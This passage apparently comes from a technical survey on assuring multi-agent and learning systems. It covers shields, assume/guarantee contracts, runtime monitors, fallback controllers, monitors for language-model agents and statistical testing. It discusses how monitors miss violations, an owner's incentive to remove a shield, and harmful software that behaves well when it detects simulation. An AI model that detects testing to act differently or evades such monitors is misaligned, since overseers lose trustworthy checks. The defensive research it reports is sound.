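Adalat and colleagues compared 15 learning methods, with and without shields, in six simulated environments. In one environment, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs to a goal. The safety property is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A shield that assumes nothing about the other two agents has to keep the runner away from the doors, because either agent might step off its plate. If both agents guarantee to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the shield can let the runner through.

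For the chosen properties, separate shields without contracts were impossible in three of the six environments, including this one. In the other three, agents with contracts received more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields, and nearly as much as a shielded central controller.

These tests were small, with two or three learning agents in the standard set-ups and three training runs per method in each environment. The program examined 12,001 candidate contracts for a line of cars and certified 22. For a food-gathering task, it examined 4,097 and certified 390. But in each environment, at most two of the certified contracts were stricter than the group property itself, so there may have been few real alternatives.

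Some of the food-gathering contracts were safe but earned little, so Adalat and colleagues turned off the bonus for seldom-tried contracts in that task to keep the program from repeatedly retrying the low-earning ones. They do not prove that the selection settles on the best contract. The agents can also learn the best safe behaviour only if some certified contract permits it. Certification searches the joint states of the environment and all the automata, so large groups would again cause state explosion.

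### Fixing who depends on whom

Engineers can avoid the circularity and the joint search by ordering the agents and letting each one rely only on those before it. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) applies this to a line of ten cars, nine of them controlled by learning agents. Each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car in front.

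Without assumptions about the other cars, no shield for a single car can guarantee this. The car behind might crash into it, and a damaged car stops and can no longer control the gap in front. The remedy is to let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The last car assumes nothing, so the dependencies are not circular.

This saved a lot of computation. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for a line of only three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. After they reduced the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine controlled cars.

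The shields also led to larger gaps between cars. Brorholt and colleagues scored driving by the size of these gaps, with lower scores being better. Shielded learning brought the score down to 26,435. The best unshielded policy reached 16,854, but it drove so close to the car in front that it risked a crash. In a second test, with ten linked units of a chemical plant, the shielded agents achieved the lower, better score, 172 compared with 291 for the best unshielded ones.

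Brorholt and colleagues wrote the guarantees by hand, which they call "an art". Their property for the cars also omits string stability, so a line of cars could keep every gap within the limits and still amplify small disturbances.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, takes the opposite approach, splitting up an existing central shield. For each situation, a program picks one safe joint action. It then tries adding actions to each agent's list of allowed actions, keeping each addition only if every resulting combination is safe and the agents can still track the shield's state.

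At the doorway, the program might start with "wait, wait". It could then add "enter" to A's list, since B can only wait. It would reject adding "enter" to B's list, because both robots could then enter together. A therefore gets what Melcer and colleagues call "right of way". If the program had checked B first, B would have got it, even if the team received more reward when A went first. Adalat and colleagues' method can instead learn from the rewards which robot should have priority.

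In a grid world with two agents, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions per state and the separate shields 22.07. There were no safety violations with either kind of shield. Rewards were similar in most tests, though separate shields did worse in a few. On one map with random starting positions, for example, the average return was 80.3 with separate shields and 88.4 with the central one. The method also has to start from a central shield, whose size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents.

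*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) also describes a way to divide the space instead of the agents. Each region has its own shield, and an agent needs approval from the shields on both sides to cross a border. According to *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents can get stuck at these borders because the shields do not share information and reject moves that would have been safe.

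### Contracts for tasks that may fail

All these contracts concern things that must never happen. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) instead uses contracts to get a team of agents with different abilities to complete a task. Each contract specifies a subtask, a time limit and a required probability of success, but not which agent should do the work.

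For instance, if a job consists of five subtasks in a row, and each succeeds with probability at least 99% from any state it might start in, the whole job succeeds with probability at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%. An owner can replace an agent without changing the calculation, provided the replacement meets the same contract.

In one test, three agents moved through a maze like a chess knight, king and rook. They pressed plates to open gates so that the king could reach a throne. A program assigned them subtasks, trained them and measured how often they succeeded. When the king did poorly on the first route, the program switched to another route and later reassigned several subtasks. In three other environments, with five training runs each, the teams succeeded in every final evaluation. Comparable methods needed about 7 to 11 times as much training time.

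Klukas and Neary point out that their success rates, including those perfect scores, are estimates rather than certified lower bounds. They also assume that only one subtask is under way at a time and that idle agents do not get in the way, neither of which would hold in a busy warehouse.

### Safety certificates that a network learns

Shields require a search through many states, which is impractical for large teams that move continuously through space. A barrier function instead assigns each situation a number, h, that is positive only if the situation is safe. The agents have to choose actions that satisfy

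h(next) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If h starts out positive, it can shrink but never reach zero, so the group stays safe. A control barrier function is one for which an action that satisfies such a condition is always available.

Suppose two robots face each other 5 metres apart and must always stay more than 1 metre apart. Let h be the distance minus 1, which is now 4, and let α be 0.2. After the next round h must be at least 3.2, so the robots may move at most 0.8 metres closer together. They can ensure this if each advances no more than 0.4 metres, a limit that is in effect each robot's contract with the other.

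This approach scales well because each robot has to consider only its neighbours, and the same function can serve every pair. For thirty robots, one function can cover all 435 pairs.

For complicated machines, it may be too hard to write h by hand, so researchers have trained neural networks to represent it. Brorholt and colleagues object that a 2021 method by Qin and colleagues, which builds the barrier condition into the training objective, encourages safety but does not guarantee it. The condition may hold in every situation the agents met during training and still fail in a new one. A proof would require verifying the trained network over all relevant situations, and the methods for verifying groups of networks still handle only small ones.

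The same problem affects learned shields. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis propose a way to learn a shield when nobody can supply a model of the environment or a safety property. Such a shield could be useful where no other is available, but engineers can trust it only as far as they trust what it was trained on.

### When the model is wrong or an owner breaks a contract

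A shield computed from a wrong model can permit a fatal action. If the model assumes that a robot's brakes work as well on a wet floor as on a dry one, the shield will let the robot drive too fast. Koenighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly. Even for their small test environments, Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of the models and found "subtle but serious bugs" before they arrived at accurate ones.

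The agents also need the right information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) note in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* that earlier shields for groups required all agents to observe the same things, and that in most real tasks they do not.

The experiments with shields and contracts were also run in simulation, and one team of researchers controlled every agent. Separate owners would need a reason to keep their side of a contract. Suppose B's contract requires it to wait until A has passed. With the rewards from the earlier doorway example, B would lose by breaking the contract while A enters in most meetings, but would gain if A became hesitant and entered in fewer than 10% of them. B's owner would then have a reason to remove B's shield, while A's shield would still let A enter on the assumption that B waits.

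A regulator or a warehouse operator could make shields compulsory, much as the Rules of the Air bind every aircraft, but someone would still have to detect broken contracts in operation. Designers could also change the rewards so that keeping the contract is always in each owner's interest. The shield would still be needed, because a robot might break a contract by mistake even when it has nothing to gain. Brorholt and colleagues chose not to assume that agents act rationally, because learned agents do not always act optimally.

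## What can be checked while the systems are running?

A proof, a contract or a shield can fail in practice because a model was wrong or another owner broke a promise. Engineers who cannot rule this out can try to avoid faults but accept that some may still occur, and prepare to catch errors before anybody gets hurt. Rushby recommends this for systems built from parts that nobody fully understands. His advice includes monitoring components against the requirements of the whole system and shutting down any that violate them.

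A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system in operation. A model checker has to cover every run the model allows, but a monitor follows only the current run, so state explosion is much less of a problem. A monitor also doesn't need information about what the systems have learned, because it checks what they do. But it can't report a problem until the run contains some sign of it.

### How a property becomes a monitor

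*Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines a monitor as a function that takes the history so far and returns one of three verdicts. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies the property, "violated" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise. Only an "unknown" verdict can change later.

A program can build the monitor from a formula in temporal logic. It turns the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it, and turns the formula's negation into a second automaton. As events arrive, the monitor keeps track of the states each automaton could be in. The verdict is "violated" if the first automaton can no longer accept any continuation, and "satisfied" if the second can't.

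For the doorway's safety property, G ¬(inA ∧ inB), the resulting monitor needs only two states. It stays in "unknown" until both robots are inside, then moves to "violated" and remains there. Monitors for complicated formulas can be far larger, and *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives a worst-case size that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

| Property | Can a finite history confirm it? | Can a finite history refute it? |
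|---|---|---|
| The robots are never both inside | No | Yes, once both are inside |
| Robot A eventually passes | Yes, once A passes | No |
| Robot A passes within 30 rounds | Yes, if A passes in time | Yes, after round 30 |
| The doorway becomes free again and again, for ever | No | No |

A monitor can never report that an "eventually" promise will stay unmet because, as *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains, it sees only the beginning of a run that could continue for ever. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes splitting "unknown" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". If no robots have collided in a doorway so far, "there are no collisions" would be presumably true, and while a robot is still waiting, "it eventually gets through" would be presumably false. An operator may find these verdicts useful, but either could turn out to be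 wrong. Giving an "eventually" promise a deadline helps, as it does with shields.

When a monitor reports that a "never" property has been violated, the verdict is definite but may come too late. A collision monitor, for example, reports a collision after it has happened. Engineers therefore monitor a stricter property that fails earlier, such as a minimum distance. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker. In another case they describe, researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris, then deliberately introduced faults. The monitors detected faults both in simulation and on a physical testbed. The tests also showed that requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation did not allow for the limits of real hardware.

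### Handing control to something simpler

A monitor's warning is useful only if something can act on it in time. In a Simplex architecture, a complex controller, which may be a learned one, normally drives the machine. When the monitor detects that the safety margin is nearly used up, a switch hands control to a simple fallback controller. Unlike a shield, which corrects individual actions, the fallback takes over completely. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but not the complex controller. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) cites Black-Box Simplex, a 2021 version of this design, for autonomous physical systems.

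The most common fallback is to stop, but that does not help a drone in mid-air. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no satellite positioning. If the drone loses its signal, it retraces its path and lands.

The monitor must act early enough for the fallback to work. For a vehicle with speed v, braking a and a delay τ between detection and braking, the distance needed is

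d = v × τ + v² / (2a)

Travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) and braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 22.5 metres to stop. A half-second delay adds 7.5 metres if the complex controller holds the speed constant, so the monitor must act when an obstacle is still 30 metres away. If the controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay, the distance rises to 33.4 metres. Engineers can leave the complex controller unverified, but they still have to allow for the worst it could do before the switch.

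Two such vehicles approaching head-on each need 30 metres to stop, so their monitors must act when they are 60 metres apart. Suppose the engineers considered only stationary obstacles and set both monitors to 30 metres. Either vehicle would pass every test with a stationary obstacle, but when the two meet head-on, each has only 15 metres. Each travels 7.5 metres before its brakes work and 7.5 metres while braking, and they collide while each is still moving at about 12 metres per second.

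Even 60 metres is enough only if both vehicles brake. If only one brakes, the other will hit it wherever it stops, so the fallback would also have to steer out of the way.

### When every fallback acts at once

Fallbacks can also interact with one another. If two cars are travelling at 15 m/s and the one in front makes an emergency stop as its fallback, braking at 5 m/s², the car behind may not stop in time. If it starts braking half a second later and manages only 4 m/s², it needs a gap of at least 13.1 metres to avoid a crash.

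A shared trigger can affect a whole fleet. If every vehicle stops when it loses its network connection, a single failed transmitter would stop them all, and they might block the crew sent to repair it. Waymo's cars caused a similar problem in the San Francisco power cut, when many of them waited for remote help at the same time.

Returning home can cause a similar problem. Ten drones inspecting the same mine might all lose their signal and fly back together to a landing pad that can take one drone per minute. If each has six minutes of battery left, four of them will run out before their turn, which a test with one drone would never show.

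Fallbacks are simple and don't learn, so a group of fallbacks is much easier to model check than a group of learned controllers. Engineers can start the model with every system already in fallback mode and check both safety and progress. For the drones, this would reveal the shortage of landing space, and the owner could then assign each drone its own emergency landing spot.

### What no single monitor can see

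A group of systems may violate a requirement without any member being able to detect it. Suppose a goods lift can carry three robots, and a fourth drives on. Each robot is on its planned route at a permitted speed, and its own records show nothing wrong. Only a monitor that combines information from all four can detect the overload.

Combining information takes time. If the two approaching vehicles rely on a central monitor and messages take 0.2 seconds in each direction, each vehicle travels another 6 metres during the 0.4-second delay, so the monitor must act when they are 72 metres apart instead of 60.

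Delays and inaccurate clocks can also make the order of events uncertain. Suppose robot B records entering a doorway at 3.9 seconds, and robot A records leaving it at 4.0 seconds. If their clocks can differ by 0.2 seconds, the robots may have been in the doorway together, or B may have entered just after A left.

Sometimes the order of two events doesn't matter, for example if one robot starts charging while another opens a door elsewhere. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* shows how to build monitors that give the same verdict for every equivalent order of events. However, the size of such a monitor can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, and the monitor would still have to wait for late messages.

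Some events never reach the monitor. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds three verdicts for monitors with a partial view. One means that the outcome is unknown but the monitor will never detect a violation. An operator should not mistake this for "satisfied", since a collision could still happen in a doorway that the camera doesn't cover.

Contracts can reduce the need to monitor the whole group centrally. If the members' guarantees together imply the group property, each member can monitor its own guarantee, and the group property cannot fail unless some guarantee fails first. For the lift, the operator could issue three electronic permits and require every robot to hold one before boarding. Each robot then needs to check only its own permit, and a failed check identifies which robot broke the rule. If a robot's owner might tamper with its monitor,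 the operator should put the check in the lift's gate instead.

### Monitoring what a proof takes for granted

A proof of the form M ∥ E ⊨ φ applies to the real system only while the environment assumption E holds. If engineers monitor E as well as the property φ, they can detect, before anything goes wrong, that the proof no longer applies.

The 30-metre braking distance, for example, assumes braking of 5 m/s². If a monitor measures only 2.5 m/s² during routine stops on a wet road, the vehicle needs 52.5 metres. It can either start braking earlier or slow to about 11 m/s, so that 30 metres is enough again.

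Assumptions about other learning systems need the same treatment. In the doorway collision, B had learned that A always takes at least 12 seconds to arrive, but A had stopped slowing down and took three. A monitor that checks the arrival time would be useless because it would raise the alarm only as A hit B. Monitoring A's speed would work better. To take 12 seconds over six metres, A has to average half a metre per second. After one second, B could have seen that A had covered two metres. B would have been inside for only a second and would have had two more seconds to back out.

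The original robots stopped checking after making their decision. B would have needed to keep checking, but it could have done so without knowing why A had changed.

Rushby suggests treating a component as failed if it violates an assumption, but he adds "(or self?)", which raises the question of which component is at fault. The doorway example shows why this is difficult to answer. A broke a pattern that B relied on, but A had no instruction to keep to it. Whichever is at fault, the safest response is for B to stop relying on its prediction and return to waiting.

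### Checking again after an update

When an assumption fails or one of the systems receives new software, engineers need to verify the group again. If a new proof would take too long, they could simulate the updated group instead. Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur (2022), in *A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots*, propose running the simulation while the robots work. Their example is two different robots carrying a load together as an obstacle approaches.

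Each robot sends live data and a simplified model of its software to a remote computer. The computer runs the models together, faster than real time, and checks whether the predicted joint behaviour meets the safety goals. The robots carry out a manoeuvre only if it passes this check. If no available configuration meets the goals, they switch to a fail-safe mode.

Cioroaica and colleagues also worry about malicious updates, because harmful software might behave well if it could detect that it was being simulated. They hope to prevent this by simulating one narrow aspect at a time, such as timing. The paper sets out a vision and reports no experiments. Simulating the current situation would establish much less than a proof about all situations.

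An update can change behaviour without any visible effect on the results. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran auctions with three language model agents. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so no agent could do better than to bid what the item was worth to it. They held 30 auctions with each of two Llama models, and the item always went to the agent that valued it most. The winner bid its true value in all 30 auctions with one model, but in only one of the 30 with the other.

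An owner who replaced the first model with the second and monitored only who won would notice no difference. Albayaydh and Zhao therefore want owners to re-validate negotiating behaviour whenever they change the model.

### Checking messages between negotiating agents

The same study tested a monitor that sits between two agents and reads their messages before delivering them. Agent2Agent, a widely used standard for communication between agents, specifies how messages travel but not what makes a valid negotiation. Albayaydh and Zhao added rules for this, for instance that turn numbers rise by one and that the deadline never changes. If a message breaks a rule, the monitor returns it to the sender. If a message only suggests confusion, such as an offer worse for the sender than its last one, the monitor flags it but still delivers it.

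In the main test, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, while the other valued A at 1 and B at 2. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total of 400 points. An even split of both goods gives 300, or 75% of the best total. Each model negotiated 30 times in free text, 30 times with a fixed message format, and 30 times with both the format and the monitor.

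| Model | Condition | Agreement reached | Average share of best total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format only | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format and monitor | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format only | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
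| Llama 4 Scout | Format and monitor | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The averages and standard deviations cover only negotiations that ended in agreement. The fixed format was enough by itself to bring agreement to 100%, but the improvement for Llama 3.1 was smaller than it looks. Albayaydh and Zhao read the model's three free-text negotiations that had been counted as failures and found that two had ended in agreements their software had missed.

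The monitor mainly made outcomes more consistent, nearly halving the standard deviation for Llama 3.1. The drop for Llama 4 Scout is small enough that it could be due to chance, with only 30 negotiations per condition. Neither model's average changed much.

Both agents in each negotiation used the same model, but agents with different owners would often use different ones. The monitor also catches only what its rules cover, so it misses a misleading argument in a correctly formatted message. The accepted cheats that spread among Vaid's agents would probably have passed a format check too.

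### Errors that arise when agents work at the same time

Agents that share files or records can make mistakes purely because of timing. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds composing a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June, although no part of the system has failed.

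Khan calls this stale generation. It occurs when one agent reads a record at time r, another writes a different value at time w, and the first completes its action at time c, with

r < w < c

Three related errors can occur: a tool disappears after an agent plans to use it, an agent bases its work on another agent's output that is later withdrawn, or actions take effect in the wrong order. A monitor attached to the shared records is well placed to detect stale generation because it has access to every agent's reads and writes.

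Khan wrote a detector for each of the four errors and proved the detectors correct with Verus, a tool that mechanically checks proofs about programs. Each detector raises an alarm exactly when the recorded history matches its definition of the error. One error depends on which work has been withdrawn. Ordinary logs don't record this, so its detector uses a broader definition and can raise false alarms.

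There are two standard ways to prevent stale generation. Locking keeps other agents from accessing a record while one agent is using it. Snapshot isolation lets agents work on the same records at the same time, but checks whether anything an agent read has changed before saving its result, and discards the result if so. Khan compared the two methods in 900 sessions with GPT-4o.

| Protection | Joint editing | Planning, then execution | Support tickets |
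|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The figures are the share of sessions with stale generation. Khan designed the editing task so that the error was bound to occur. The remaining 3% came from agents that read an outdated ticket and passed on a decision without saving anything, so snapshot isolation did not check them. A stricter version also checks these agents, and Khan proved that it always prevents the error.

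Protection was fairly cheap. In the clearest comparison, the stricter version used about 8% more tokens on one task (tokens are the units of text that providers charge for). Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Costs rise when agents often compete for the same record, because they have to regenerate each discarded result.

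Khan also found the ordering error in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, which runs all the tool calls from one turn at the same time. GPT-4o-mini had to set up a database in five steps, the last of which opened it to live traffic. It requested several steps at once in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the steps took effect in the wrong order. In some cases, traffic was sent to a database that did not exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem by requesting one step at a time. The tools and their delays were simulated, but the requests and the LangGraph code were real.

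The conversation record still listed the steps in the right order, so a monitor reading only this record would have missed the error. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that rules about an agent's history can't be enforced without trustworthy records. In all 33 turns where a model had requested several steps, running them one at a time removed the error.

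It is unclear how common these errors are in practice. Khan found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs from existing agent frameworks, but few of those runs involved agents reading and changing the same records. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions modelled on a published design with a shared workspace.

Not every alarm matters, either. When Khan repeated some of the affected steps with up-to-date information, agents reviewing a document decided differently in all 43 cases, agents resolving a ticket in 18 of 33, and agents writing new text in none of 100. The proofs guarantee that the detectors find the defined pattern, but not that the pattern is harmful.

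### When blocking an action leaves the task undone

Research on monitoring single language model agents is further along. Most tools check one action at a time, so they can miss a harmful sequence of individually ordinary steps, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* examines monitors that check the whole sequence against a temporal property.

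Other monitors estimate risk before a rule is broken. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) first records many runs of an agent and sorts the situations into a small number of states, such as "stove on, agent in the kitchen". It then counts how often the agent moves from each state to each other state. The monitor uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and steps in when that probability falls below a chosen threshold.

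For example, suppose an agent in the kitchen with the stove on turns it off 90% of the time and leaves the room 10% of the time. Once outside, it returns 70% of the time, and otherwise there is a fire. If p is the probability of staying safe from inside the kitchen, then

p = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 × p

so p is about 97%. From outside the kitchen it is 0.7 × p, or about 68%. With a threshold of 80%, the monitor would step in as soon as the agent left the room.

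In tests with simulated household agents, prompting the agent again at such moments reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents completed 80.4% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agents completed fewer tasks than with prompting. In driving simulations, the monitor provided up to 15.84 seconds of warning without false alarms. As with AgentGuard, the probabilities would need updating if the agent continued to learn.

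Dantas and colleagues report a less encouraging result from a test of agents that handle customer transactions. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The share of unsafe actions blocked is therefore a poor measure of success on its own, because a monitor that blocked every action would score 100% while preventing the agents from helping any customers.

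Offering the agent a permitted alternative may help. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which checks an agent's next action while the language model is still writing it and steers the model towards one that satisfies the rules. On retail and airline tasks, it raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

The household and customer service results each come from one study of single agents, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of both as very low. They add that current monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short periods. In a group, other agents may be waiting for a blocked agent's unfinished work, and neither study measured what happens to them.

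## What can simulation, testing and safety cases show?

A runtime monitor, like a model checker, can only check properties that somebody has written down. People who watch a whole group of systems, in simulation or at a test site, may also notice behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. But they learn only about the runs they watch, so what they find depends heavily on which runs they choose.

### Turning a surprise into a property

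Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, imagine a delivery vehicle in a factory yard that repeats its route so precisely that it wears out the grass. The vehicle may meet every requirement, because none covers grass. Someone who notices the damage can add a requirement, such as varying the route or keeping to certain surfaces.

A new requirement has to be precise before anyone can check it. Suppose a simulation of thirty delivery robots shows their queue stretching across a fire exit. An engineer could mark out the floor in front of the exit, let "blocked" be true whenever a robot has stood there for more than five seconds, and write

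G ¬blocked

Engineers can then search a model for violations, monitor the real warehouse for them, and include the check in every later simulation.

Harel and colleagues propose software detectors that search event records or video and extract short descriptions of behaviour that the specification does not require, forbid or allow. They admit that this looks impossible without some specification of what counts as unexpected. They also say it is not clear how to describe a pattern formally, even after a person has spotted it.

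### Searching for behaviour nobody specified

Searching for runs that differ from all earlier ones is a partial answer. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, did this with eight identical robots. Each robot could sense only whether another robot was in its line of sight. The same four numbers controlled every robot: a forward speed and a turning speed for when it saw another robot, and a second pair for when it did not.

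A program simulated the group with many different settings of these numbers. For each run, a neural network converted a video into a list of numbers, so that similar behaviour gave similar lists. The novelty of a run was its average distance from the 15 most similar runs so far:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₅) / 15

The program favoured the most novel settings and varied them over 100 generations. It then sorted the 5,000 results into ten clusters and returned one example from each for people to examine. The searches found robots gathering in the middle, spreading out, and following one another in a circle.

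The behaviours such a search finds depend on how it describes each run. When Mattson and colleagues used five hand-designed measurements instead, such as average speed and scatter, the search never returned the spreading-out behaviour. A search of warehouse runs that recorded only the robots' speeds might miss a queue across the fire exit.

Results also depend on how closely the simulator matches the real robots. Mattson and colleagues measured their robots' friction and sensing and adjusted the simulator to match. Of 30 group behaviours found in the adjusted simulator, 20 worked on real robots at the first attempt and 27 within three attempts. With an unadjusted simulator, only 4 of 18 worked at the first attempt. That simulator also produced two behaviours the real robots could not perform, because it let robots slide along walls and past one another.

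A safety engineer would treat those two behaviours as false alarms. It would be worse if real robots did something dangerous that the simulator could not reproduce. The comparison could not find such cases because it started from behaviour found in simulation.

### Searching for failures

When engineers know what counts as a failure, they can search for it directly. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) tested groups of trained agents by varying their starting positions. Their genetic algorithm ran 200 starting arrangements and picked the two in which the group earned the least reward. It mixed and slightly altered these to make the next 200, then repeated the process. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was as low as the worst 5% in random testing.

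In one task, four agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks. About 27% of the episodes in the genetic search failed, compared with 5% in random testing. With six agents, the search did no better than random testing.

Gross and colleagues also looked for starting positions where the agents' predictions of total reward disagreed. Agents trained on a shared reward should predict roughly the same total, so if one predicts 100 and another predicts 20, at least one is wrong. In a two-agent communication task, a genetic search that ran only cases with this kind of disagreement found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, compared with 1,250 in 25,000 episodes of random testing.

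This filter sometimes led testing to find fewer failures. With three agents on the landmark task, adding it to random testing reduced the failure rate from 5% to 3.4%. It also requires access to the agents' internal estimates, which competing suppliers may refuse to share. Because "failure" here means low reward, some failures may come from one incompetent agent rather than poor coordination.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for the most likely way a system could fail. The test system was a prototype of ACAS X, a successor to the collision avoidance system on today's airliners. A learning program influences the random events in a simulated encounter and receives a score with three parts:

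- a bonus if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically
- a penalty equal to the distance by which they miss, if the encounter ends safely
- the logarithm of the probability of each step along the way

Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole run, so the program gives likely accidents higher scores than unlikely ones. For example, three disturbances that each have a probability of 1 in 10 score −6.9 in total, while a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 100,000 scores −11.5.

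The program does not need access to the software's internal workings. It can also compare two versions of the software by searching for encounters in which only the new one fails. This would be useful whenever one member of a group receives an update. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships, where the disturbances can include weather and sensor noise.

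The share of failures in a search does not estimate the failure rate in service. The genetic search reached 27% by selecting bad starting positions. To estimate that rate, engineers need random trials under conditions like those the group will meet in service.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a group fails in each trial with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

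(1 − p)ⁿ

If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n trials produce no failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the collision rate is 1 in 1,000 robot meetings. At that rate, a warehouse where robots meet 10,000 times a day could have ten collisions a day. Engineers would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one collision every 100 days.

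The number of trials needed grows quickly when systems come from different suppliers. Systems from 20 suppliers form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testing each pair and group 3,000 times would take almost four million trials. If one supplier then releases a new version, 19 pairs and 171 groups of three contain it, and retesting them takes another 570,000 trials. Simulation can run this many trials, but physical retests lasting a minute each would take more than a year on one test site.

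Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such cautious bounds can mislead people who reuse them in later calculations. Suppose each of the 190 pairs passes 300 trials, which gives a bound of 1% per pair. Adding the bounds suggests up to 1.9 expected failures each time every pair meets once. But the pairs have completed 57,000 trials between them without a failure, so the expected number is below about 0.01. One bad pair could still account for all the expected failures by failing in 1% of its meetings.

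All these calculations assume that the systems will behave in future as they did in the trials. The two delivery robots at the doorway had met 300 times without a collision, which would put the upper bound on their collision rate at 1% of meetings. But that bound no longer applied once both robots had changed their policies.

One remedy is to treat a whole period of learning as a single trial. Engineers could simulate the robots from delivery through a year of meetings and updates, then start again with fresh robots. If 3,000 of these simulated years passed without a collision, the chance of a collision within a year would probably be below 1 in 1,000. Calvano and colleagues similarly ran 1,000 separate sessions in which pricing programs learned together. Testing this way takes far more computing, and the result holds only if the real robots learn from similar experiences.

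### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

A test also needs a requirement, and a requirement for a group should describe the group as a whole. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out a process for assuring the emergent behaviour of robot swarms. Its example is a public cloakroom where robots store and fetch jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

| Stage | What engineers do | In the cloakroom |
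|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Identify hazards and give the swarm safety requirements | Robots might block an important route |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable limits | Fewer than 10% of robots stand still outside the delivery area at any time |
| 3. Data | Decide what robots can know and how to measure success | Robots share data only within 5 metres |
| 4. Emergent behaviour | Design rules for individual robots that produce the desired group behaviour | Limit each robot's speed to reduce hard collisions |
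| 5. Verification | Choose a suitable method for each requirement | Test motor faults physically or in simulation, but use a probabilistic model for robots standing still |
| 6. Deployment | Record expected gaps between tests and reality, then test the real swarm | Start in a controlled storage area, with a way to shut down every robot |

Engineers can return to earlier stages when they find a problem. Many of the requirements cover partial faults. For example, if half the robots have motor faults affecting half their wheels, the number standing still must rise by less than 10%. Such faults can matter more than a complete breakdown. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) mentions a robot that held the whole swarm in place because its wheels did not turn while everything else worked.

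Abeywickrama and colleagues had a safety engineer review the requirements, and checked all but one of them in a simulator. They did not apply the whole process to a complete system, and they left out robots that learn.

### Where the simulations and real robots disagreed

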